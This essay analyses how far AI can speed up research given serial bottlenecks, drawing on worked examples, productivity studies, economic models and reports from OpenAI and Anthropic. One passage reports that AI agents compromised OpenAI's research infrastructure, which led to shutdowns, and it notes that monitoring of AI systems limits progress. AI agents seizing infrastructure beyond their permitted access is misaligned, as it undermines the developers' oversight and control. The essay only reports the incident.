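Suppose a programme to develop a new battery takes five years. The team spends one year on measurements its designers need, two years designing ten batteries, and two years running all ten through a durability test. Extra thought can't shorten the measurements or the test, so three of the five years are serial. AI then speeds up the design work a hundredfold.

If the team still wants ten designs, it finishes designing them in about a week and the whole programme in 3.02 years, a speed-up of 1.66, just below the ceiling of 5/3. If the team instead keeps designing for two years, it can test 1,000 designs. Without AI, that would have taken 200 years of design plus the three serial years, so the scaled speed-up is 203/5, or 40.6. Under either plan, no battery can pass the durability test before the end of year three.

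| Plan | Designs tested | Years to finish | Expected quality of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 5 | 1.5 |
| With AI, same goal | 10 | 3.02 | 1.5 |
| With AI, ten times as many designs | 100 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| With AI, same schedule | 1,000 | 5 | 3.2 |

The last column shows how many standard deviations the best battery is above the average design, assuming that quality is normally distributed. Designing for ten weeks instead of one improves the best battery by one standard deviation, while the next 94 weeks add only 0.7. The team also does not have to choose between speed and breadth, because it can start testing its first ten designs after a week and add others as it finishes them.

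The estimate of 1,000 designs could be too high because some ideas may be duplicates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for duplication in a model of automated AI research, where progress depends on research effort raised to a power λ. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times the design effort would give the battery team only ten times as many distinct designs.

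### A fixed goal and a fixed date

Forecasters often confuse when a team will reach a particular goal with how much it will achieve by a particular date. In the battery programme, the serial share of the work without AI is 3/5, or 60 percent, for ten designs and 3/203, or 1.5 percent, for 1,000. The lower share limits the speed-up to about 68 times, which is the correct ceiling for someone who wants 1,000 designs, but someone who wants ten still has to wait three years. A low serial fraction in an old project may therefore mean only that the project included a lot of divisible work.

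Scaled speed-up does not bring a fixed goal forward, and a race against a rival usually has a fixed goal. Suppose a country needs a defence against a weapon that its rival will deploy in two and a half years, and developing any defence involves the same three serial years as the battery. With a hundred times as much design work, the country would have more designs under test on that date, but no proven defence. Building a single decisive device is also a fixed goal. A hundred more bomb designs would not have made the Manhattan Project's plants work faster.

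If the rival needs four years, AI lets the country either have a first defence after 3.02 years instead of five, or spend a full year on design, test 500 candidates and still be ready in time.

Pursuing more technologies at once may also matter more than these examples suggest, because governments seldom know in advance which technology will prove decisive. If one programme has a 5 percent chance of producing a decisive technology, 20 independent programmes have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. Running more programmes can also make the first success come sooner. If a programme is equally likely to take any time between three and eight years, it takes 5.5 years on average, but the first of 20 such programmes finishes after 3.2 years on average.

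The first result may also be far better. If a rival has tested ten designs of similar average quality, the best of the battery team's 100 designs will beat the rival's best 91 percent of the time. Testing 100 designs delays the team by only nine weeks.

These are good reasons to value breadth when any of several results would do, but they are weaker if similar copies of one AI system run all the programmes. However many programmes there are, none can deliver a result sooner than the shortest serial time among them.

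Predictions of very fast progress often combine the two questions. Forethought argues that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Its main reason is the amount of research effort. Worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. If progress means the number of new technologies, much of that century's progress could come from developing many technologies in parallel. But a century of progress also includes long chains in which engineers needed one technology before they could develop the next. A chain of ten technologies, each needing three years of serial work, takes 30 years however many researchers work on it.

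When serial stages are shorter, more of them fit into the same period. The biomedical project described by Hebenstreit and colleagues shrinks from 36 months to 3.6, so a laboratory could complete ten such projects in a row in the time one used to take. Forethought's forecast therefore depends on shorter serial stages as well as more research.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* uses Amdahl's law to explain Amodei's similar forecast for biology. If 90 percent of scientific labour is routine and 10 percent is a serial chain of insights, the greatest possible speed-up is tenfold, which would compress a century into a decade. However, these percentages are assumptions, and they are shares of labour rather than calendar time. Amodei's own forecast also relies partly on breadth.

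### When a larger goal lengthens the serial stages

Gustafson reported that, "as a first approximation", the serial part of a computer run does not grow with the size of the problem. In a technology project, it may. A team that tests 1,000 batteries needs a hundred times as much space as one that tests ten. Suppose the team has to spend six months enlarging its test facility once it knows the designs, and another six months comparing the results. The serial time rises from three years to four. To finish within five years, the team would have only one year for design, so it would test 500 batteries instead of 1,000. If it waits for the larger facility before testing anything, its first result arrives six months later.

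Computer scientists have a similar problem. According to course notes from Indiana University, a realistic formula for parallel computing needs an extra term that grows at least logarithmically with the number of processors. Combining results in pairs would produce logarithmic growth, since ten results take four rounds to combine and 1,000 take ten, a fairly mild increase for a hundred times as many results.

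*The Novelty Bottleneck* models a larger penalty. If n people direct AI agents on a shared task, the time they need is

T = cE/n + (β + γτ)n.

Here E is the size of the task and c is the human effort that each unit of it requires. β is the effort of coordinating with each extra colleague. γτ is the effort of integrating what that colleague's agents produce, and it rises with their output, τ. Adding people reduces the first term but increases the second. With the best team size for each task, T grows with the square root of E, so a task four times as large takes twice as long. Under Gustafson's law, a larger team could finish it in the same time.

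In the paper's example, AI agents multiply each person's output by ten and cut the human effort per unit of work by the same factor. The best team size falls from 100 people to 18, but the task still takes 55 percent as long as before. The costs in this example are invented, so two studies of programmers give better evidence of what happens when one stage of a project suddenly produces far more.

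### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double code changes per engineer within a year. Developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

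AI probably did not cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median code change grew from 35 lines to 61.

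The added work about doubled the number of changes each reviewer handled, because total changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. If the company had kept the old load per reviewer and the same human checks, it could have handled only about half of the new volume. Instead, it moved much of the checking to AI.

| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
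| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Changes labelled as AI-written took about 22 percent longer to go from the first saved version to a final decision than other changes by the same developers in the same month, after adjustment for size. Output per month can therefore double even though individual changes take longer. These times start at the first saved version, so they leave out any time AI cut from the earlier work and don't show that AI made the whole job slower.

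At this company, the added work mostly became added results, counting a change as a result if the company accepted it. The share of changes that developers merged into the product fell only from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reversed earlier changes did not rise. But these measures can miss defects that appear slowly, and He and colleagues could not measure how much the extra changes were worth to customers. They found that AI raised output by 44 percent in code projects created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. The work of fitting changes into an old system may partly explain the difference, although the newer projects also used more modern technology.

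### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the added work further toward its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a non-adopter who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

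| Output | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises | All tools together, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Changes submitted for review | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Software releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180 percent, while releases rose by 30 percent. Some of the extra lines may be wordier code, but that can't explain why releases grew so much less than commits.

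Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of reviewing, integrating and releasing it. With the values that they fitted to the autocomplete results, multiplying the output of one stage by A multiplies the output of the next by

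(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

However large A becomes, this never exceeds 1.59. Applying the formula in turn to each of the five steps between lines of code and releases shows that even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if people put no more effort into the later stages. Like Amdahl's law, the model sets a ceiling, but on how much is produced in a fixed period instead of how fast a fixed task is done. Supervised agents raised releases by more than 9 percent because they also help with some of the later stages. Demirer and colleagues treat the fitted values as suggestive because the model is highly simplified.

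More releases did not lead to more use either. By April 2026, about 100,000 new apps were appearing in Apple's store each month, up from 30,000 to 50,000. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were worse or whether users had no more attention to give. Their data also cover barely a year of AI agents, so use may still catch up.

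Both studies show that extra work produces extra results only to the extent that later stages can handle it. The software company increased that capacity by automating review. Across GitHub, much of the increase in coding had not yet reached releases. Neither study measures how soon a particular program was finished, so neither gives a speed-up for a fixed goal.

This gap may narrow, since each generation of AI tools has helped with later stages than the one before. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer also advises companies to move people and money towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. The battery team could similarly pay for more test equipment instead of more design work. It would then have more tested batteries by year five, but each test would still take two years.

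## Combining the stages into one estimate

When people ran the invented project, it took ten years: 3 of design, 3 of experiments, 2.5 of building a plant and starting production, and 1.5 of approval. Suppose AI leads it instead. Design now takes 0.05 years, or about 18 days. The experiments take one year, because the team needs fewer rounds and loses less time between them. The plant work takes 1.5 years, and half a year of it overlaps with the experiments. The regulator takes as long as before. The total is

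0.05 + 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.55 years,

a speed-up of 2.8. If the regulator decides in three months instead of 18, the project takes 2.3 years, a speed-up of 4.3.

The old serial fraction of 0.7 gave a ceiling of 1.43, which is correct if only design gets faster. The rest of the gain comes from stages that the old calculation treated as fixed.

The new durations are guesses, so it helps to change them one at a time. The alternatives in the table mostly come from the worked examples for each stage.

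| Assumption | Speed-up in a slower case | Speed-up in a faster case |
|---|---|---|
| Design takes 0.05 years | 2.6 (0.3 years) | 2.9 (no time at all) |
| Experiments take 1 year | 2.5 (1.5 years) | 3.0 (0.75 years) |
| Plant work takes 1.5 years | 2.6 (1.75 years) | 3.5 (3.5 months, no overlap) |
| Half a year of overlap | 2.5 (none) | 3.3 (one year) |
| Approval takes 1.5 years | 2.8 (18.5 months) | 4.3 (3 months) |

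The combined estimate depends most on how long approval takes. A review can be done in three months, as it was for the full approval of Pfizer's vaccine, but few products get that much attention from officials.

Approval matters this much only because the other stages have shrunk. The same 15-month cut makes the AI-led project 1.54 times as fast, but it would have made the human-led project only 1.14 times as fast. Design accounts for 2.95 of the 6.45 years that AI saves, more than any other stage, but further improvement in design could save only another 18 days.

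The order of the stages matters too. If the regulator can review the product while builders finish the plant, the 18 months of approval start as soon as the experiments end, and the project takes 2.55 years. Cutting approval to three months would reduce the total only to 2.05 years, because the plant would still need a year of work after the experiments end. A forecaster therefore has to recalculate the critical path after each change.

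### Jones's model of research tasks

Adding up durations works for a single project with a known plan. A whole field of research has no single critical path, so economists use formulas that combine many tasks into a rate of progress. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into tasks that either people or machines do. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it does, how well it does them, and bottleneck strength, θ, which describes how far the least improved tasks limit the whole. Progress is proportional to

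(average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ),

where r is the output of each task. With θ = 1 this is an ordinary average, and enough improvement in one task can raise it as high as one likes. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which small values dominate. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks in the way that produces the fastest progress. In his examples machines take a third of the budget, roughly the share of American research spending that does not go on labour. If AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, his formulas give

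largest increase in the rate of progress = A^(1 − 1/θ),

where A is one divided by the share of present spending that goes to all the other tasks. The θ = −1 column below contains Jones's results, and the other columns apply the same formula.

| What becomes infinitely productive | A | θ = −3 | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the existing machine tasks | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
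| All existing machine tasks | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| All of those and 25% of human tasks | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 8 |
| All of those and 90% of human tasks | 15 | 37 | 225 | 3,375 |

So at θ = −1, even unlimited improvement at the tasks machines already do would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. Taking over more of the human tasks would have a much larger effect. Jones calculates that a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of those tasks, however good it is at them. If AI takes over 80 percent of them, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now.

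A is also the ceiling that Amdahl's law would give if shares of spending were shares of time. At θ = −1, Jones's ceilings equal A squared, because the laboratory gains twice. In the last row, the improved tasks no longer slow progress, which makes it 15 times as fast. The laboratory then moves all its money to the remaining human tasks, which get 15 times as much as before, and this multiplies the speed of progress by 15 again.

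That second gain depends on whether a laboratory can buy more of the slow work. It might hire 15 times as many people for the remaining tasks, although Trammell's limit on parallel research suggests they could not all work usefully at once. If the remaining task is waiting for patients in a trial to recover, spending more does little to speed it up, and 15 is a better estimate than 225. Jones's model also measures progress per dollar, and a field can progress much faster without any one of its projects finishing much sooner.

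### Where θ comes from

Jones uses −1 as a typical value of θ, based partly on Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), who studied teams of scientists and inventors. They found that citations to a team's work usually depend more on its less-cited members, and lie near the harmonic mean of the members' individual scores. For two colleagues with scores of 1 and 10, the harmonic mean is 1.8 and the ordinary average is 5.5.

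Using this value for AI assumes that a result from human teams transfers. Jones notes that the study varied the people in a team, not the machines, and argues that the same principles apply. They may not, because a brilliant scientist rarely has time to redo a weaker colleague's share of the work, while an AI system might. We also can't tell from the study whether better thinking can make up for missing equipment, such as a microscope. Scientists also differ from one another far less than the AI in the table's last row would differ from today's machines.

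Jones also has evidence that does concern machines. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't advanced thousands of times faster. AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well but hasn't sped up drug design as a whole by very much. These cases are good evidence that θ is below zero, but they aren't enough to distinguish −1 from −0.5, and the last row of the table shows how much that difference matters. They also involve narrow tools, with people still doing most of the remaining work.

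The study of GitHub developers and their software releases estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which implies a θ of −3. That is a tighter bottleneck than Jones assumes, but the estimate describes how people released software in the first year or so of AI agents.

### The argument over *AI 2027*

The forecast *AI 2027* depends on much larger speed-ups than any in the invented project. In April 2025, Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speed-ups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. The forecast estimates how long people would take to pass each milestone with no AI help and no growth in computing power, then divides that time by an assumed speed-up. The last column below simplifies this by keeping each speed-up constant until the next milestone.

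| Step | Years for people alone | Speed-up when the step begins | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 | 0.8 |
| To AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task | 95 | 250 | 0.4 |

Together these steps take people 117 years and AI less than two. By the end, the assumed speed-up is 2,000.

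Newman thought this left no room for anything to go wrong. Engineers who try to speed up a system often run into Amdahl's law at factors as small as two, and besides running experiments, developing AI involves collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking for safety. *AI 2027* had answered a simpler version of the objection by pointing out that an AI could more than double the rate of progress just by choosing better experiments, even if running them took as long as before. Newman replied that progress is not simply the product of two such factors, and that people can't compensate for every bottleneck in this way.

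Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that the AIs would also do their weakest activities 30 times faster. He added that *AI 2027* defines its milestones by those weakest activities. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the whole job of the best human researcher, so by definition it doesn't need a person for any part of that job. Newman agreed that his argument from Amdahl's law had mostly depended on misunderstanding the milestones. He still doubted that AI would reach them as soon as the forecast expects, or that reaching only the "superhuman coder" milestone would speed up research fivefold.

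Greenblatt was right about the definition, but a broader definition also makes the milestone harder to reach. An AI that lacks even a few of the necessary skills doesn't qualify, and Newman's original argument applies until one does. A missing skill matters more when the speed-up is larger. If people still have to do 2 percent of the original design work in the invented project at their old pace, the project takes about three weeks longer and the speed-up stays at 2.8. But AI research can't become more than 50 times as fast if people still have to do 2 percent of it at their old pace.

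### Whether thought can replace computing power

Greenblatt told Newman that the better objection to *AI 2027* was a shortage of computing power for experiments, since AIs that think fast would still have to wait for their programs to run. He doubted that the shortage would be decisive. He guessed that the median employee at an AI company gets about a tenth as much out of the same computing power as the best employee. An AI that exceeded the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would get a hundred times as much as that employee, though nobody knows whether the scale continues that far.

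In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies with the same total computing power.

| Company | Researchers and engineers | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 800, none above the present median | 1 week |
| Normal | 4,000 | 1 year |
| Automated | 200,000, all as good as the world's best | 50 years |

Greenblatt, who did most of the writing, expects the normal company to need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow company's total progress. If losing that much thought would slow progress so much, he argues, gaining a similar amount should speed it up about as much, so the automated company should progress at least ten times as fast as the normal one. His best guess is 20 times, which is well below the fiftyfold increase in thinking speed, so even he expects the fixed computing power to hold the automated company back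 considerably.

The comparison helps expose inconsistent beliefs, but it relies on a guess about a company that nobody has run, and the two changes may not be symmetric. As the essay acknowledges, a wheat farm that loses 99 percent of its water will lose most of its crop, while one with a hundred times as much water will hardly grow more. Greenblatt doubts that AI research works this way, because the computing power available for it grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years and remained useful. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), objected that researchers lack experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, and that the number of these had not grown.

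Tom Davidson made the fullest case that thought can replace computing power, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI algorithms at an accelerating pace without new hardware. Davidson starts with a formula like Jones's, in which thought and computing power have equal weight and computing power stays fixed. Unlimited thought would then make progress at most 2^(1/|θ|) times as fast.

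| θ | Ceiling on the speed of AI software progress |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 102 |

With the same equal weights and θ = −1, Jones's formula would give 4 instead of 2, because the laboratory in his model can spend the money it saves on more of the scarce input. Davidson excludes such spending because he wants to know what happens before anyone builds more chips.

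Economists' estimates for the wider economy, such as −0.4 for American manufacturing, would rule out a very fast explosion. Davidson gives several reasons to expect θ to be closer to zero in AI research:

- The estimates come from firms whose ratio of workers to equipment varied by about a factor of two, and AI could change that ratio by many factors of ten.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making every researcher as good as the best would speed up progress sixfold.
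- They mostly cover short periods. Over longer periods firms find ways to use whatever has become plentiful, and fast-thinking AI might do this in days or weeks.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If an algorithm needs half as much computing power to reach the same ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.
- Researchers need only one good route. They might learn from small experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or build better software around existing models.

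The point about experiments needing less computing power is the most important, because it challenges the assumption that one input stays fixed. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest models and grow as fast as they do. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run each year fell over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power, but algorithms kept improving. This is strong evidence against the view that progress depends on large experiments alone. It is weaker evidence against the view that progress depends partly on them, because AI companies also hired many more researchers during those years, which may have partly made up for having fewer large experiments.

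Davidson concludes that θ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defines this as a gain within one year, with no new hardware, equivalent to having 100,000 times as much computing power for training. He presents the work as a rough research note and says he could change his mind.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the bottleneck directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.6. At that value, thought can replace computing power and there is no ceiling. But when Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of the largest models,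 the elasticity was indistinguishable from zero. In that case, extra thought achieves nothing without more large experiments.

The second result is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the company's training computing power, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of possible large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The two results are opposite and rest on only 27 observations, so they can't settle the dispute. Training data may be another limit, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out.

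### When bottlenecks fail to stop explosive growth

A bottleneck sets a ceiling only while AI can't do the tasks that cause it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which the automated share of work can keep rising. Better AI speeds up research on AI software, chips and other technologies, which improves AI again. It also raises output, some of which pays for more computing power and research. But new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if the two feedback loops together outweigh these diminishing returns.

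If output doubles in a year and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the doublings take 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … years. This series sums to five, so output would become infinite in five years. Economists call this kind of explosive growth a singularity. Some physical limit would intervene first, so the model would stop applying before then.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards that threshold as automating one in ordinary goods production. In another calculation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

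These results assume that θ is 0. At that value, enough improvement in some tasks can always make up for a lack of improvement in others, so neither the 13 percent nor the six years accounts for bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks important. They also show that growth can still explode with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

Jones's formula helps to explain why. At θ = −1, the ceiling is 2.25 before AI automates any human tasks. If AI automates half of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling rises to 9 after one year, 36 after two and 144 after three. Each year's ceiling limits progress, but progress never has to stop there because the ceiling keeps rising. If automation stalls at 90 percent of the original human tasks, the ceiling stays at 225 however much better the AI becomes.

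This result shows only what is possible. Davidson and colleagues do not claim automation will be fast enough, and they note that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach very high growth. Their condition also concerns tasks that workers perform. When a battery spends two years in a durability test, most of that time requires no labor, so there is no worker for AI to replace.

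### From software to physical technology

Davidson's reasons for optimism about AI research apply much less to most physical technologies. He contrasts AI research with a washing-machine factory, where improving every step of production would bring much smaller gains and there is no equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

Better AI algorithms make the next AI experiment cheaper, but a better battery doesn't shorten the next battery's durability test. A company can also copy a finished program to its existing computers in minutes, while a new battery needs a factory. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that much research may need equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but thinks drug development and particle physics may accelerate only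 modestly because experiments make up so much of the work.

AI research and physical research differ in degree, since some physical research also has cheap small-scale tests or good simulations. AI research also depends on chip factories, so a software explosion would have to run on existing chips, at least at first.

Even if AI software improved explosively, faster thinking alone would save the invented project little time, because design already takes only 18 days. Better AI would help more if it shortened the other stages, and it might arrive partway through the project. The application reaches the regulator 2.05 years after the project starts, so a forecaster should base the estimated length of the review on the AI that officials are likely to be using by then.

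## Checking the estimate against work AI has already led

Projects in which AI has already done much of the thinking offer a partial check on estimates like these. Mathematics has almost no physical stages, while AI research needs computers, biology needs laboratories, and medicine also needs patients and regulators.

### The local smoothing conjecture

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says roughly that even if a wave focuses sharply at one moment, it is far less focused at a typical moment. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026. By the next day OpenAI also had the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Yang's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company then asked outside experts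 how to release it. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October.

Turning a proof into a form that computers can check used to be a long project. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, in 1998. He began a computer-checked version in 2003, and his team finished it in 2014. The two proofs are too different to treat the ratio of eleven years to one day as a speed-up, but the comparison suggests how much shorter a stage that consists only of thought can become.

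Consulting people and preparing the release took seven of the eight days between proof and publication. This delay was a choice, since OpenAI could have published on 19 October. The proof has no obvious speed-up figure either, because the 35 years since 1991 weren't one continuous project. Mathematicians worked on the conjecture on and off, and spent some of that time building methods for other problems.

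Understanding the proof is a separate stage. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts the company released that day as "raw research data" and says OpenAI asked experts to organise groups to study them. One of the other two results, in computer science, also has a proof in Lean. The third, in physics, has to be checked by expert readers, which will probably take much longer.

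OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours, and that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement in such a proof matches the original problem, and four days after the release nobody had done so. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised another 14 that day.

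The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of these results. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all 372 papers would find new uses for the ideas, some of them practical. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI. The serial fraction therefore depends on the goal here too. Finding out whether a statement is true may take a day, but human experts can't build on the proof until they have learned it.

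### AI research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June they had worked less in total than the people did.

OpenAI released a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November. By October, researchers averaged 5.7 agent workdays a day each, according to The Rundown AI. Such figures measure how long agents run. That is a poor guide to how much they achieve, and success rates are a better one.

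| Tasks given to agents | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | – | 25% |

The figures for the last two kinds of task appear in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Suppose each kind took half of a researcher's time, agents did their successful tasks instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace. The researcher would still have 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.48 of the old work, a 2.1-fold speed-up, and writing code would make up 78 percent of what remained. The improvement since March may partly reflect researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed.

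In the September report, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An interruption can add much more calendar time than work. If an agent could do a six-hour task in one hour but stops once and waits three hours for an answer, the task takes four hours, and the speed-up falls from 6 to 1.5.

Waiting for technical help has become less common. Attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning remains a tiny share of what agents produce.

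Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so the record doesn't show how much agents contributed. Forum user Grendel1209 (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026) reads the November charts as showing that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, even though agent use had risen about tenfold since July. One would expect this if computing power limits the number of experiments, much as the later stages limited software releases in the GitHub study. The agents may also have helped researchers design better experiments, which a count would not measure.

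Safety measures also caused delays. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down a service that training runs depended on. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved capacity to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. The restriction therefore delayed work on one model much more than it reduced total research.

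OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to be "increasingly" held back by how far developers can trust their monitoring of AI systems (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A forecaster who copied the list of stages from an older AI project would leave out this monitoring stage.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Agent runtimes and experiment counts don't measure how much sooner a company reaches a given level of ability. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated something close to that at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

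Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would reach a given score in half the time. This is the nearest thing in AI research to a speed-up for a fixed goal, although it covers only well-specified tasks and compares Anthropic with its own past.

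METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that computing power for experiments matters too, and that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

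software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective labour and computing power stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55 (1.46) times as fast. If computing power also doubles, progress becomes twice as fast. Labour alone would account for slightly less than half of that gain, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below 50 percent. The formula sets θ to 0, and labour alone would achieve less if the bottleneck were tighter.

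Another of Anthropic's measures suggests that handing tasks over to AI does not explain all of the estimated speed-up. In August its AI model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, weighted by the time people would need. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1/0.74, or 1.35. If METR's estimate of about 2 is right, AI must also have helped people with the tasks they still led, or more computing power must have provided the rest of the speed-up. However, Amdahl's law requires shares of calendar time, which may differ from shares of working time.

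Use of AI has grown much faster than measured progress. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, describes spending that would rise about 4,000-fold in a year if it kept doubling monthly, while METR's best estimate for Anthropic was a doubling in the pace of progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Heavy use of AI with a modest effect so far could reflect either a tight limit on acceleration or agents that have only recently become useful.

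### Anthropic's search for new enzymes

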